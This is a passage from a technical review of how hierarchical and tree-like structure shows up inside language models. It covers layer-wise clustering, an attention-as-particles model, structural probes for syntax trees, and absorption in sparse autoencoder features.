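Fine-tuning, or further training on a particular task, mainly affected this second half. Doimo and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 1,065 or 1,439 questions and then tested it without examples in the prompt. In the later layers, the questions formed four or five large clusters that followed the answer letter (A, B, C or D) instead of the subject. In Llama 3 8B, these clusters held more than 70 per cent of the questions, and the ARI with the answers reached about 0.25, compared with less than 0.05 for few-shot prompts. In Llama 3 70B, few-shot prompts also produced answer clusters, with an ARI of 0.35 to 0.40, compared with 0.45 after fine-tuning. A division into four letters has no levels, so fine-tuning made the clusters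 sharper but not more hierarchical.

### Communities among token embeddings

Token embeddings already form some groups before the first layer. Khatir, Kabra and Reddy (2024), in *Aligned at the Start*, studied the input embeddings of ALBERT, T5 and Llama 3, as well as GloVe vectors. They linked each token to its k nearest neighbours by cosine distance, with stronger links to closer neighbours. They then used the Louvain method to divide the network into communities with more internal links than expected by chance.

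Lowering k gives smaller communities. In Llama 3, the number of communities rose from 7 at k = 100 to 844 at k = 50 and 32,535 at k = 6, where each had about four tokens. In ALBERT, the broadest communities separated names of people and places from adverbs, word fragments and symbols. At k = 75, names of people separated from names of places, and places separated by country. On average, 81 per cent of the members of these name and place communities matched outside databases. At the smallest values of k, the communities depended more on the form of words than on their meaning.

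The printed algorithm applies each new value of k inside the communities it has already found, so the communities are nested by construction. A fairer test would divide the whole vocabulary separately at each k and check whether the small communities fit inside the large ones. It would also need random vectors for comparison, since the Louvain method can find communities even in random networks.

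Communities can also have an internal order that no tree describes. Of 203 tokens for years, 96 per cent were among the three nearest neighbours of both the year before and the year after. This suggests that the years lie along a line or curve, which a dendrogram would cut into arbitrary pieces.

### Attention as attraction between particles

The studies above show clusters but do not explain how a network could form them. Geshkovski, Letrouit, Polyanskiy and Rigollet proposed a mechanism in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023). They treat the tokens of a text as particles on a sphere and the depth of the network as time. Token i has a vector xᵢ of length 1, which moves according to

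dxᵢ/dt = P(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = exp(β xᵢ · xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(β xᵢ · xₖ).

The weights wᵢⱼ come from a simplified attention step. They are larger for more similar tokens, and β sets how strongly they depend on similarity. P removes the part of the sum along xᵢ, so xᵢ turns without changing length.

Every token turns towards a weighted average of all the tokens, so they tend to cluster. As they move, the sum of exp(β xᵢ · xⱼ) over all pairs never decreases, and it is largest when all the tokens coincide. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) reviews proofs that in three or more dimensions, almost every starting arrangement ends in a single cluster. Other equilibria exist, such as two tokens at opposite poles, but they are unstable.

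Rigollet also shows that this motion is a form of mean shift, a clustering algorithm that moves each point towards higher estimated density. In this simplified model, attention therefore pulls tokens towards density peaks like those Doimo and colleagues looked for, although here the peaks also move.

### Three tokens on a circle

On a circle, each token has an angle θ, and the equation becomes

dθᵢ/dt = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ).

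Suppose "owl" starts at 0 degrees, "hawk" at 30 and "trout" at 110, and β is 9. The owl's attention weights are 0.77 for itself, 0.23 for the hawk and about 0.000004 for the trout. Owl and hawk each move towards the other at 0.23 × sin 30°, or about 6.6 degrees per unit of time. The trout moves towards them at only 0.03 degrees per unit of time.

After about 4 units of time, the two birds are within 1 degree of each other, near 15 degrees on the circle, and the trout has hardly moved. The remaining gap of 95 degrees takes about 800 units to close. The first 35 degrees take nearly all of that time, and the last 60 take only about 11 units. An observer would therefore see two clusters that appear fixed for a long time and then suddenly merge.

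The delay comes from the exponential in the weights. Two tokens separated by an angle φ, with no others nearby, approach each other at the speed

2 sin φ / (1 + exp(β(1 − cos φ))).

When β is large, a moderately larger angle makes the approach many times slower. With β = 1, the trout would start moving at about 23 degrees per unit of time, faster than the gap between the birds closes, so there would be no separate stages.

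### Long-lived clusters and staged mergers

The 2023 paper reported long phases with several clusters in simulations but could not explain them. Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, proved that if n tokens start in small, well-separated groups, each group tightens and then stays near its starting place for at least

(ε/n) · exp(β(1 − α)),

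where ε measures the width of the groups and α is the largest cosine between tokens in different groups. In their simulation of five tokens on a circle with β = 4, two clusters formed by about time 9 and lasted until about 356.

This theorem assumes that the groups already exist. *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models* (Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi, 2024) studies how such groups could form from tokens spread almost evenly over the sphere. Small irregularities grow into a regular pattern that depends on β. In simple cases, the number of clusters grows roughly as the square root of β.

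The clusters then merge in stages. *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime* (2025) shows that, as β grows without limit and time is rescaled to match, only the closest pair of clusters moves and merges, leaving another pair as the closest. Geshkovski and colleagues prove a full sequence of mergers only for specially arranged tokens on a circle, and they change the equations so that tokens that get close enough fuse. Tokens never quite meet under the original equations, so recording mergers requires a threshold, such as an angle of 1 degree.

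If merged tokens stay together, the history of mergers is a dendrogram with time as its height, and the merger times form an ultrametric. In the example, owl and hawk merge at about time 4, and both merge with trout at about time 800.

Distance would not always work as the height. For example, three clusters in a flat space could be separated by distances of 1, 1.01 and 1.01. When the closest pair merges at its midpoint, the new cluster is only about 0.88 from the third, so the second merger would be lower than the first.

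The tree exists only across layers, because a single layer shows only the clusters that remain at that depth, and the differences inside them soon become too small to measure. By contrast, Doimo and colleagues built each dendrogram from a single layer. The particle model would also produce a tree from meaningless input, as clustering software does, so a tree would not show that the text is hierarchical.

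For random input in high dimensions, the tree would be close to a star. Tokens that start at equal angles to one another stay that way and all merge at the same time. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosines between random vectors have a standard deviation of about 0.016. With β = 9, a difference of that size changes the time before tokens merge by only about 15 per cent. Clearly separated stages therefore require either a much larger β or tokens that are already grouped.

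### From the particle model to real networks

The particle model uses the same simple attention weights throughout, whereas each layer of a real transformer has many attention heads with their own learned matrices. In *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026) randomly initialized the value matrices, which determine what attention passes on. They proved that this randomness prevents the collapse into one cluster and that two tokens can end up at opposite points. Their result applies to networks before training. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) finds that, in a simplified model with two tokens, attention that changes over time can also keep tokens in separate clusters.

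The particle model also omits feed-forward networks, which may reverse the clustering. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (2026) adds trained feed-forward networks to the equations. The tokens cluster and stay clustered through most of the middle layers. In the final layers, the feed-forward networks can move them apart again in a direction that improves the prediction, and a dendrogram cannot represent this separation because its clusters only merge.

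Other changes affect the speed of clustering more than the outcome. In a causal model, tokens attend only to earlier tokens, but they still form clusters that merge later. In a simulation in *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024), 200 tokens formed seven clusters by time 150. These clusters hardly moved until at least time 500 and later merged one after another. GPT and Llama models rescale vectors before attention instead of after it. In a symmetric case that Rigollet analyses, this slows the final approach to a single cluster, and the remaining gap shrinks as 1/t² instead of exponentially.

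Long texts make separate clusters harder to maintain, because each token spreads its attention over more others. Rigollet considers n tokens whose pairwise cosines all equal ρ, and sets β = γ log n. As n grows, a single attention step makes all the outputs nearly parallel if γ is below 1/(1 − ρ), and leaves their cosines unchanged if γ is above it. With 1,000 tokens and ρ = 0.5, the boundary is at about β = 14.

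Limited depth is probably the greatest obstacle to seeing a whole tree. If one layer counts as one unit of time, a 32-layer model would merge the owl and the hawk by about layer 4, but the trout would still be almost 95 degrees away from them at the last layer. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* likewise describes the long-lived clusters as more relevant to practice than the final state. A real model might therefore complete the first mergers but not the later ones.

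Measurements on trained models give better evidence that tokens gather into clusters than that they do so in stages. Rigollet reproduces histograms of the inner products between tokens in ALBERT XLarge at layers 0, 5, 30 and 48, and the values are increasingly concentrated near 1 at later layers. ALBERT is unusually close to the particle model because it uses the same weights in every layer. However, the standard version has only 24 layers, so the histograms for layers 30 and 48 come from applying those weights more times than the model normally does. We also can't tell from the histograms which tokens merged or in what order. A test for staged merging would have to follow the tokens of a text through the layers and check whether those that join a cluster stay together. The depth pattern in the Hyperbolicity Atlas can't replace this test because it is unclear what its values measure.

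Attention between the hidden states cannot have caused the apparent merging of clusters that Doimo and colleagues observed, because the states come from separate prompts. The later clusters also regroup the questions rather than simply combining earlier clusters. With few-shot prompts in Llama 3 70B, most clusters at layer 7 consist largely of a single subject. Between layers 40 and 77, about 80 per cent of the questions lie in five large clusters, and in four of these, more than 90 per cent of the questions share an answer letter. Since a subject normally includes questions with all four answers, its cluster must have split and its questions joined those from other subjects.

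## Syntax trees recovered from the words of a sentence

Besides taxonomies and subject areas, researchers have looked for the grammatical tree of each sentence in the hidden states at its words.

In a dependency tree, every word except the root depends on one other word, called its head. The root of "The owl near the trees sleeps" is "sleeps". "Owl" depends on "sleeps" as its subject, "The" and "trees" depend on "owl", and "near" and the second "the" depend on "trees". In some grammars, "near" is the head of "trees" instead. The table shows the number of links on the path between each pair of words.

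| | owl | near | the | trees | sleeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| owl | | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| near | | | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| the | | | | 1 | 3 |
| trees | | | | | 2 |

Five pairs of words are at a distance of 1, and these pairs are the tree's five links. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) proves that the distances determine the tree, except for the direction of its links, and that the tree determines the distances.

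The distances form a tree metric but not an ultrametric, because "owl" lies halfway between "The" and "sleeps", as "bird" did between two species. No sentence of three or more words gives an ultrametric, since at least one word must have two neighbours in the tree. Dendrograms suit the other common kind of parse tree, which groups words into nested phrases and has words only at its leaves.

### The structural probe

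Hewitt and Manning's structural probe is a matrix B that multiplies the hidden states from one layer. If hᵢ is the state for word i (the average, if the word has several tokens), the probe's distance between two words is

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖².

This should match d(i, j), the number of links between them. Hewitt and Manning chose B to minimise the average error

(1/n²) Σ |d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²|, summed over all pairs of words,

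where n is the number of words in a sentence, and added this up over all training sentences. The sentences and their parses came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated newspaper text. Training changes only B, and the same B has to work for every sentence.

The parse of a new sentence is the minimum spanning tree of the probe's distances, which is the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. The usual score, UUAS (undirected unlabelled attachment score), is the share of these links that are correct. If the probe linked "sleeps" to "trees" instead of "owl", the example would have four of its five links correct and score 80 per cent. Linking each word to the next one would score 40 per cent, because only "The owl" and "the trees" are correct links.

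| Source of the tree | Correct links (%) | Correlation with true distances |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo word vectors without context | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| Average of nearby word vectors | 51.7 | 0.61 |
| ELMo word vectors, untrained network layer | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |

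A second probe adds the direction of the links by matching the squared length of Bhᵢ to word i's depth below the root. In layer 16 of BERT large, the word with the lowest predicted depth was the true root in 90 per cent of sentences, compared with 64 per cent for the untrained layer.

### Why squared distance works

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked consistently better than ordinary ones, and left the reason for future work. The geometry of trees suggests an explanation. In the example, "trees" has three neighbours, "owl", "near" and "the", which are 2 apart from one another. Ordinary Euclidean distance cannot reproduce this arrangement because "trees" would have to be halfway between every pair of its neighbours, which is impossible, as it was for "bird" and three species. Squared distance can reproduce any tree if each link has its own direction at right angles to the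 others, as with the steps of a taxonomy. An exact fit for n words needs n − 1 directions, so the example needs five.

When Hewitt and Manning limited the number of dimensions that B could output, accuracy stopped improving at 64 or 128 dimensions for ELMo and both versions of BERT, which they found curious. A sentence of 50 words needs 49 directions in any model, so the shared limit may reflect sentence length more than how the models store syntax.

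### How much of the tree the probe supplies

The probe might get many links right even if the language model had never computed how the words in the sentence were related. For BERT large, the matrix B can have over a million adjustable numbers, and its training data contain the correct trees. If the hidden states recorded little more than each word's part of speech and position, the probe might still learn to place articles near the nouns that follow them, and subjects near verbs. Hewitt acknowledges a version of this problem in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, his own explanation of the method. He says that a probe shows only that a model encodes something in a form the probe can extract.

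The most informative check in the table is an untrained layer, which is the same size as ELMo's first layer but has random weights. With ELMo's word vectors as input to this layer, the probe got 59.8 per cent of links right, 10.9 points more than linking neighbouring words. Training the layer added another 17.2 points. Much of the probe's success therefore doesn't require learned processing of context, although most of ELMo's lead over linking neighbouring words depends on it.

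Word vectors without context contain no positions, so two occurrences of "the" in a sentence have the same vector, and their distance is 0 whatever B is. A probe could score low on these vectors for that reason alone, so the low score doesn't rule out that the probe supplies much of the grammar itself when it has positions.

Limiting the probe's output dimensions reduces how much it can learn. With 64 dimensions, the matrix B for BERT large has 65,536 numbers, a sixteenth of the full matrix, and accuracy barely drops. But a probe of that size could still learn simple rules about parts of speech.

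Control tasks, which Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, test for memorisation. Each word type gets a random label that stays the same in every sentence, and the probe has to learn these labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) cites this work as showing that linear probes are highly selective. High selectivity makes it less likely that a probe has merely memorised facts about individual words. It doesn't rule out learned rules such as "articles belong to the next noun", because these rules don't help with random labels and so would not raise the control score.

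Agarwal and colleagues subtracted each word's embedding from its hidden state before training their probes, which removed some information about word identity. The probes still got more than 70 per cent of links right in the best layer of T5 3B, although most of that model's layers scored low. They could therefore recover much of the tree from what the layers had added to the embeddings.

Sentences with nonsense words, such as "The povic near the trelts blicks", are a harder test because the grammar is intact but a probe can't use what it has learned about word meanings. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) tests two probes this way, and Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, cite it as evidence that probes may not generalise to such sentences. If a probe fails, it may have relied on word meanings, or the language model may itself parse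 invented words badly.

In their own tests, Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the predictability of words in context had little effect on accuracy. This need not contradict the nonsense-word result, because an unexpected real word still has a familiar part of speech and other words it commonly appears with, both of which an invented word lacks.

### Results on causal language models

Most current language models, unlike BERT, are causal, so no choice of B can give the correct distance between words in every sentence. In "The children knew the owl", "owl" depends directly on "knew", so the distance between them is 1. In "The children knew the owl slept", "owl" depends on "slept", which depends on "knew", so the distance is 2. A causal model has the same hidden states at "knew" and "owl" in both sentences, because the sentences differ only after "owl". Any probe of these states must therefore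 give the same distance for both sentences and be wrong for at least one of them.

Despite this limit, probes recover many syntactic links from causal models. Diego-Simón and colleagues trained probes on layer 16 of Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT large, using 11,827 sentences from online text. The probes were far more accurate than the raw hidden states or a baseline that links each word to the next. Agarwal and colleagues studied 32 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters and found that the best layer was usually in the first half of the network.

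The errors show that the probes depend on word order. Diego-Simón and colleagues put adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". When the two were three words apart, the share of correct subject–verb links fell by about 40 percentage points. Accuracy also fell with depth in the tree. For links whose head was ten levels down, the probes did no better than the raw hidden states.

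In sentences with three nested clauses, the innermost subject and verb are adjacent, as in "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves". The probes recovered this innermost link more easily than the outer ones, so word order mattered more than depth. For the innermost pair, the raw hidden states did as well as the probes.

The probe also had trouble with sentences like the owl example, in which a noun stands between the subject and the verb. It tended to link the verb to both nouns. A syntax tree of six words has only five links, so an extra wrong link must replace a correct one. These mistakes were more common when the nearer noun also agreed with the verb, as "tree" does in "The owl near the tree sleeps", and when the verb had the wrong form for its subject. BERT had less trouble with such sentences. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest three possible causes: most links in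 the training trees join adjacent words, the models may encode syntax in a nonlinear form, or they may not encode it fully.

Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, measured probe accuracy separately for each grammatical relation. Two factors predicted most of the variation between relations: the distance between the related words in the sentence, including how much that distance varies, and the diversity of the head words. This held for models of different sizes and architectures. If the probes detected only abstract grammatical relations, there would be no reason for accuracy to depend on the number of words in between, so the result suggests that they also pick up word order and vocabulary.

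### Relation types and the polar probe

The structural probe's distance is the same in both directions and does not distinguish a subject from an object. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) also uses the direction of the difference B(hᵢ − hⱼ). The length still indicates whether two words are linked, and the direction indicates the type of relation. Reversing the link reverses the sign of the difference, which shows which word is the head.

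A polar probe has to compromise between encoding tree distance as squared distance and encoding relation type as direction, because the two codes cannot both be exact. Squared distances add up when the links are at right angles, which requires a different direction for each link, but labelling relations by direction requires links of the same type to be parallel. In "the small brown owl", for example, both adjectives depend on "owl" through the same relation. If that relation always had the same direction and length, "small" and "brown" would land on the same point, at distance 0 instead of 2.

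The compromise seems to do little harm. Diego-Simón and colleagues tested sentences with added adverbs and found that the polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly with distance than the structural probe's. They suspect that having to predict relation types makes a probe rely less on superficial cues.

### One probe for sentences and WordNet

Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, applied the structural probe's method to taxonomies as well as sentences. For syntax, they used trees from the same online texts that Diego-Simón and colleagues had used. For taxonomy, they took 35,352 WordNet noun senses, each with one word or phrase, and defined the distance between two senses as the number of "is a" links between them. They trained a separate probe for each task and kept about a fifth of each category's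 members for testing. The table gives the correlation between true and predicted distances in the best layer.

| Model | Syntax | WordNet |
|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec 2.0 (94 million parameters, English speech) | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The gap between the columns doesn't show that language models represent grammar better than meaning, because the taxonomy is far larger than any sentence's tree. Most of these probes had 200 output dimensions, enough to fit a tree of 201 words exactly, and almost no sentence is longer than that. Fitting a taxonomy of 35,352 points exactly would take over 35,000 dimensions, several times as many as Llama 2 13B's hidden states have. Orhan and colleagues also tried two-dimensional probes, which can fit only three points exactly. These reproduced the broad groups of mammals well but not the individual links.

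The scores also need baselines. Speech models trained on music or environmental sounds scored relatively well on syntax, but only because their distances followed word order. Those distances matched a chain of neighbouring words about as closely as the real trees, while the distances in speech models trained on English matched the real trees better.

Shared words cause a similar problem for WordNet, since "dog" and "hunting dog" are close both in sound and in the taxonomy. A large speech model trained on French reached a correlation of 0.126 on English nouns, slightly above the 0.118 of the smallest Pythia model. Correlations of around 0.1 may therefore be weak evidence that a model represents meaning. Llama 2's scores are well above that level. In text models, the correlation also rises after the first layers, so it does not come from the input embeddings alone.

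The same probes can track how structure develops during training. In the English speech model, the structure of speech sounds emerged first, then a weak taxonomy, then syntax, and each stage needed roughly ten times as much data as the one before. Orhan and colleagues say that the order of taxonomy and syntax is still unresolved, partly because the taxonomy scores were so low. They also tested whether categories within WordNet emerge one after another, as Saxe and colleagues' theory predicts, but did not find this pattern. This counts against a simple version of that theory, though they did not separate common words from rare ones.

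A model may not need the exact distances. Orhan and colleagues point out that the distance from "dog" to "river" matters less than the distance from "dog" to "cat". They trained another probe to recover which items are neighbours instead of how far apart they are. This probe recovered the links better than the distance probe and showed a similar course of training.

### Hyperbolic probes

A Poincaré probe maps hidden states into a hyperbolic ball and measures distances there. Chen and colleagues introduced one for BERT in 2021 and reported that it recovered parse trees better than a Euclidean probe. Its advantage should be largest when the probes use few dimensions, because hyperbolic space can represent a tree in very few dimensions with little distortion.

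Squared Euclidean distance in 64 dimensions can fit a tree of 65 words exactly, so using a different space would do little to improve the Euclidean probe on ordinary sentences. Most of its errors must have other causes, such as information missing from the hidden states or having to use the same matrix for every sentence. If a hyperbolic probe still does better with many dimensions, the mapping into the ball may have helped it learn the trees, which would strengthen the objection that probes supply structure. The case for hyperbolic probes is stronger for WordNet, because an exact Euclidean fit would need far more dimensions than the models have.

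Diego-Simón and colleagues still list non-Euclidean probes as a direction for future work. A fair comparison with Euclidean probes would give both kinds the same number of parameters and run both on an untrained network as well as the trained one. If a hyperbolic probe improved the trained and untrained scores by the same amount, that would not show that the model's own geometry is hyperbolic.

### Whether predictions follow the tree

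If language models use the trees that probes recover, one might expect models with more accurate trees to be better at grammar. To check this, Agarwal and colleagues tested their 32 models on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical point. A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, for example "The owl near the trees sleeps" rather than "The owl near the trees sleep".

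Across the models, the structural probe's score accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in BLiMP accuracy, which was not statistically significant. For agreement between subject and verb, the figure was below 1 per cent. The relationship was significant in only one of the 13 areas of grammar, the agreement of words like "herself" with the nouns they refer to. Even that result may be accidental, because Agarwal and colleagues also trained a control probe to predict similarity of meaning between words with the same part of speech, and its score predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, which have little to do with meaning.

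They also checked individual sentences in four difficult sets, including one on agreement across a distracting noun. For most models, finding the crucial link and choosing the correct sentence coincided in only 40 to 60 per cent of cases in three of the sets, which is similar to what two unrelated events would produce.

This negative finding leaves open whether models use the trees causally, although Agarwal and colleagues argue that it "preempts" the question. All the models might use an encoded tree but differ in grammatical accuracy for other reasons, in which case a comparison between models would show little. The probe may also miss links that the model can use. The results do show that a probe score is a poor substitute for testing a model's grammar.

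A causal test changes the encoded tree and observes what the model predicts. For example, one could give BERT "The owl near the trees" followed by a hidden verb, and alter the state at the verb's position until the probe places it next to "trees" instead of "owl". If the model uses this tree for agreement, the plural "sleep" should become more probable. The edit follows the gradient of the probe's distance, which for the state hᵢ is

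2BᵀB(hᵢ − hⱼ).

Every such step lies in the directions that B reads, so the rest of the state stays the same.

Agarwal and colleagues report that Tucker and colleagues made edits of this general kind in 2021 and changed models' behaviour in predictable ways, but that the effects were not robust across models or probes. Agarwal and colleagues also mention Eisape and colleagues, who altered GPT-2's states while it was generating text.

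As with Sakata and colleagues' edits to taxonomies, a failed edit would not prove that the model ignores the tree, and a successful one may have changed something besides syntax. In the owl example, moving the verb's state towards "trees" could just add the information "plural". Making the same edit in "The owls near the trees" would test this, because the verb there should be plural whichever noun it depends on. If the edit made "sleep" more probable there too, its effect in the original sentence would probably not come from the tree.

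## Broad and narrow features in sparse autoencoders

Unlike structural probes, which need correct trees to train on, a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features from hidden states alone, without labels. If some of these features are broader versions of others, that hierarchy cannot have come from an annotator, but it could still come from the size of the dictionary and the training objective.

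### What counts as a hierarchy of features

An autoencoder's encoder multiplies the hidden state x by a matrix, adds a constant vector and sets most of the results to zero. The remaining numbers fᵢ are the activations of the features, and a feature is active if its activation is above zero. The decoder has one fixed vector dᵢ per feature and adds these vectors up in proportion to the activations:

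x̂ = Σ fᵢ dᵢ + b.

Training reduces the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² while keeping few features active. Some versions add a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations, while others, called TopK, keep only the k largest activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) used dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for GPT-2 small, whose hidden states have 768 numbers. In the smallest dictionary, about 35 features were active at a time.

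*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) defines one feature as the parent of another if it is active whenever the other is. With real data, researchers usually allow exceptions and measure coverage, the share of the child's activations during which the parent is also active. If "owl" is active on 50 tokens, "bird" on 1,000, and both on 48, then "bird" covers 96 per cent of "owl" but "owl" covers only 4.8 per cent of "bird". A feature can have several parents under this definition, so the hierarchy need not be a tree.

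Coverage depends only on when features are active, and the distances between their decoder vectors can show a quite different structure. Suppose the hidden state for "owl" is the sum of three directions, animal, bird and owl. "Hawk" is animal + bird + hawk, "trout" is animal + fish + trout, and "oak" is plant + tree + oak. All nine directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

A dictionary with one feature per direction represents each word with three active features. The hierarchy is visible in the activations, since "animal" is active whenever "bird" is, but not in the decoder vectors, which are all equally far apart. A dictionary with only four features, one per word, can also reconstruct every state perfectly, with one active feature per state. It has no broad features, but its decoder vector for "owl" has a cosine of 2/3 with "hawk", 1/3 with "trout" and 0 with "oak".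 The corresponding cosine distances are 1/3, 2/3 and 1, in the same proportions as the distances of 2, 4 and 6 in the original four-word ultrametric. The same hierarchy in the hidden states can therefore appear in either the activations or the distances between decoder vectors, depending on the dictionary.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when one feature in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Leask and colleagues cite a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, that split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. In a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for those that begin with a capital "L". They don't consider such splits a problem in themselves, since both features remain easy to identify.

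Feature absorption is harder to notice. The broad feature survives but is inactive in some cases that a narrower feature covers. The pressure towards sparsity explains why. Suppose that a quarter of all tokens begin with "s" and that one token in twenty is "snake". With separate features for "begins with s" and "snake", the word "snake" needs two active features and every other s-word needs one, an average of

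0.05 × 2 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.30 active features per token.

If the decoder vector for "snake" also includes the "begins with s" direction, the broad feature can stay inactive on "snake". The average falls to 0.25, and the reconstruction is still perfect.

Chanin and colleagues prove that partial absorption also helps. Let s and n be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "begins with s" and "snake". The encoder uses s − δn and n, and the decoder uses s and n + δs, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). Reconstruction is perfect for every δ, and the average sum of activations is

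p(snake) · (2 − δ) + p(other s-words).

This falls steadily as δ rises, so training favours full absorption. The proof assumes the decoder vector can grow longer. If its length is fixed at 1, as in some implementations, the merged feature needs an activation of √2 (about 1.41), which is still below 2.

In a simulation with four features and the same frequencies, the autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When a narrow feature occurred only together with a broad one, the broad one was absorbed. Partial absorption remained even when the narrow feature occurred without the broad one 5 per cent of the time.

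### Absorption in real models

Chanin and colleagues found a feature in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B that is active on most words beginning with "s", but not on "short", where a feature for variants of "short" is active instead. This second feature's decoder vector has a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction of a "begins with s" probe, about a fifth of the main feature's. But its activation on "short" is about five times as large, so it adds a similar amount of that direction to the hidden state.

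They then asked the model for the word's first letter. Switching off the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for "S" over other letters. After they removed the probe's direction from the feature, switching the feature off had no significant effect. The model was therefore using the first-letter direction contained in the "short" feature, even though the dictionary's first-letter feature was inactive.

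The absorption rate is measured on words whose first letter a linear probe identifies correctly. A word counts as absorbed if all the main features for its letter are inactive and a single other feature, partly aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect on the answer. The measure misses cases where several features share the absorption or the main feature is only weakly active, so it probably underestimates the rate. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the letter information to another position.

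Every dictionary they tested showed absorption, including hundreds for Gemma 2 2B and fewer for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Rates were higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports an absorption rate of 0.49 for a standard dictionary of 65,536 features with an average of 40 active. All these rates are for first letters, which are easy to label exactly. Rates for taxonomies, such as owls and birds, could differ.

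### Do larger dictionaries only split features?

If larger dictionaries only split the features of smaller ones, the features from several sizes would form a tree. Leask and colleagues tested this by adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time. Adding a feature reduces the reconstruction error if it carries new information and increases the error if it duplicates existing features. In GPT-2 small, features mostly reduced the error when their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder vector in the smaller dictionary.

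By this criterion, 657 of the 1,536 features in one dictionary (over 40 per cent) were new compared with a dictionary of 768, so they had no clear parent in the smaller one. One of them, a feature for the phrase "make sure", had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with its nearest counterparts there. Other features closely resembled several features in the smaller dictionary, but a tree allows each feature only one parent.

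Sparsity can also explain these multiple parents. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six features, one for each colour and each shape, needs two active features to represent a blue square. A dictionary of nine features, one for each combination, needs only one. That is one fewer active feature, as with "snake", although colours and shapes are not nested.

Leask and colleagues then trained a second autoencoder on the decoder vectors of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It approximated each vector as a sum of about four of its own 2,304 features and explained 55 per cent of the variance. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital "E". GPT-4o mini, given descriptions of the parts, picked the right original feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance.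 Einstein's feature therefore falls under several unrelated broader features, one of them based on spelling. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete set of basic units.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

Bussmann and colleagues changed the training objective so that broad features would survive in large dictionaries. Their Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the Russian nesting dolls, has to reconstruct each hidden state several times, using only the first m features each time:

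loss = Σ ‖x − x̂(first m features)‖², summed over the chosen sizes m.

For Gemma 2 2B, the dictionary sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Suppose "begins with s" is among the first 2,048 features and "snake" is not. The state for "snake" is s + n, which has a squared length of 2. The smallest dictionary's squared error is 1 if the broad feature is active and 2 if absorption has made it inactive. Absorption now increases the error, which can outweigh the benefit of having fewer active features.

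In children's stories, a standard dictionary of 300 features had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, "Lily" had its own feature and the general one was no longer active on it. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 also learned a specific feature for "Lily" but kept the general one active. In Gemma 2 2B, with 40 active features on average, the Matryoshka method reduced the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05, and identifying a first letter took one feature instead of three. Reconstruction was slightly worse, with 70 per cent of the variance explained instead of 72, and training took about 50 per cent longer.

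This objective partly produces the order from broad to narrow, because the first features have to reduce the error on as many tokens as possible without the later ones. It doesn't link particular features to each other, so researchers have to find each feature's parent afterwards, usually from coverage.

### Autoencoders with built-in trees

Other designs build the links between broad and narrow features into the network. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) builds on Park and colleagues' geometry of broader and narrower concepts. Its autoencoder has a small dictionary of broad features, each with its own dictionary of narrower features that the network uses only when the broad feature is active. In *Tree SAE* (2026), Cao, Nhat and colleagues assign each feature a parent, sometimes changing the assignment during training, and set the feature's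 activation to zero whenever its parent is inactive. This makes coverage 100 per cent by design, so, like the zero triangle violations in N'guessan's p-adic networks, it is not evidence that the tree is correct.

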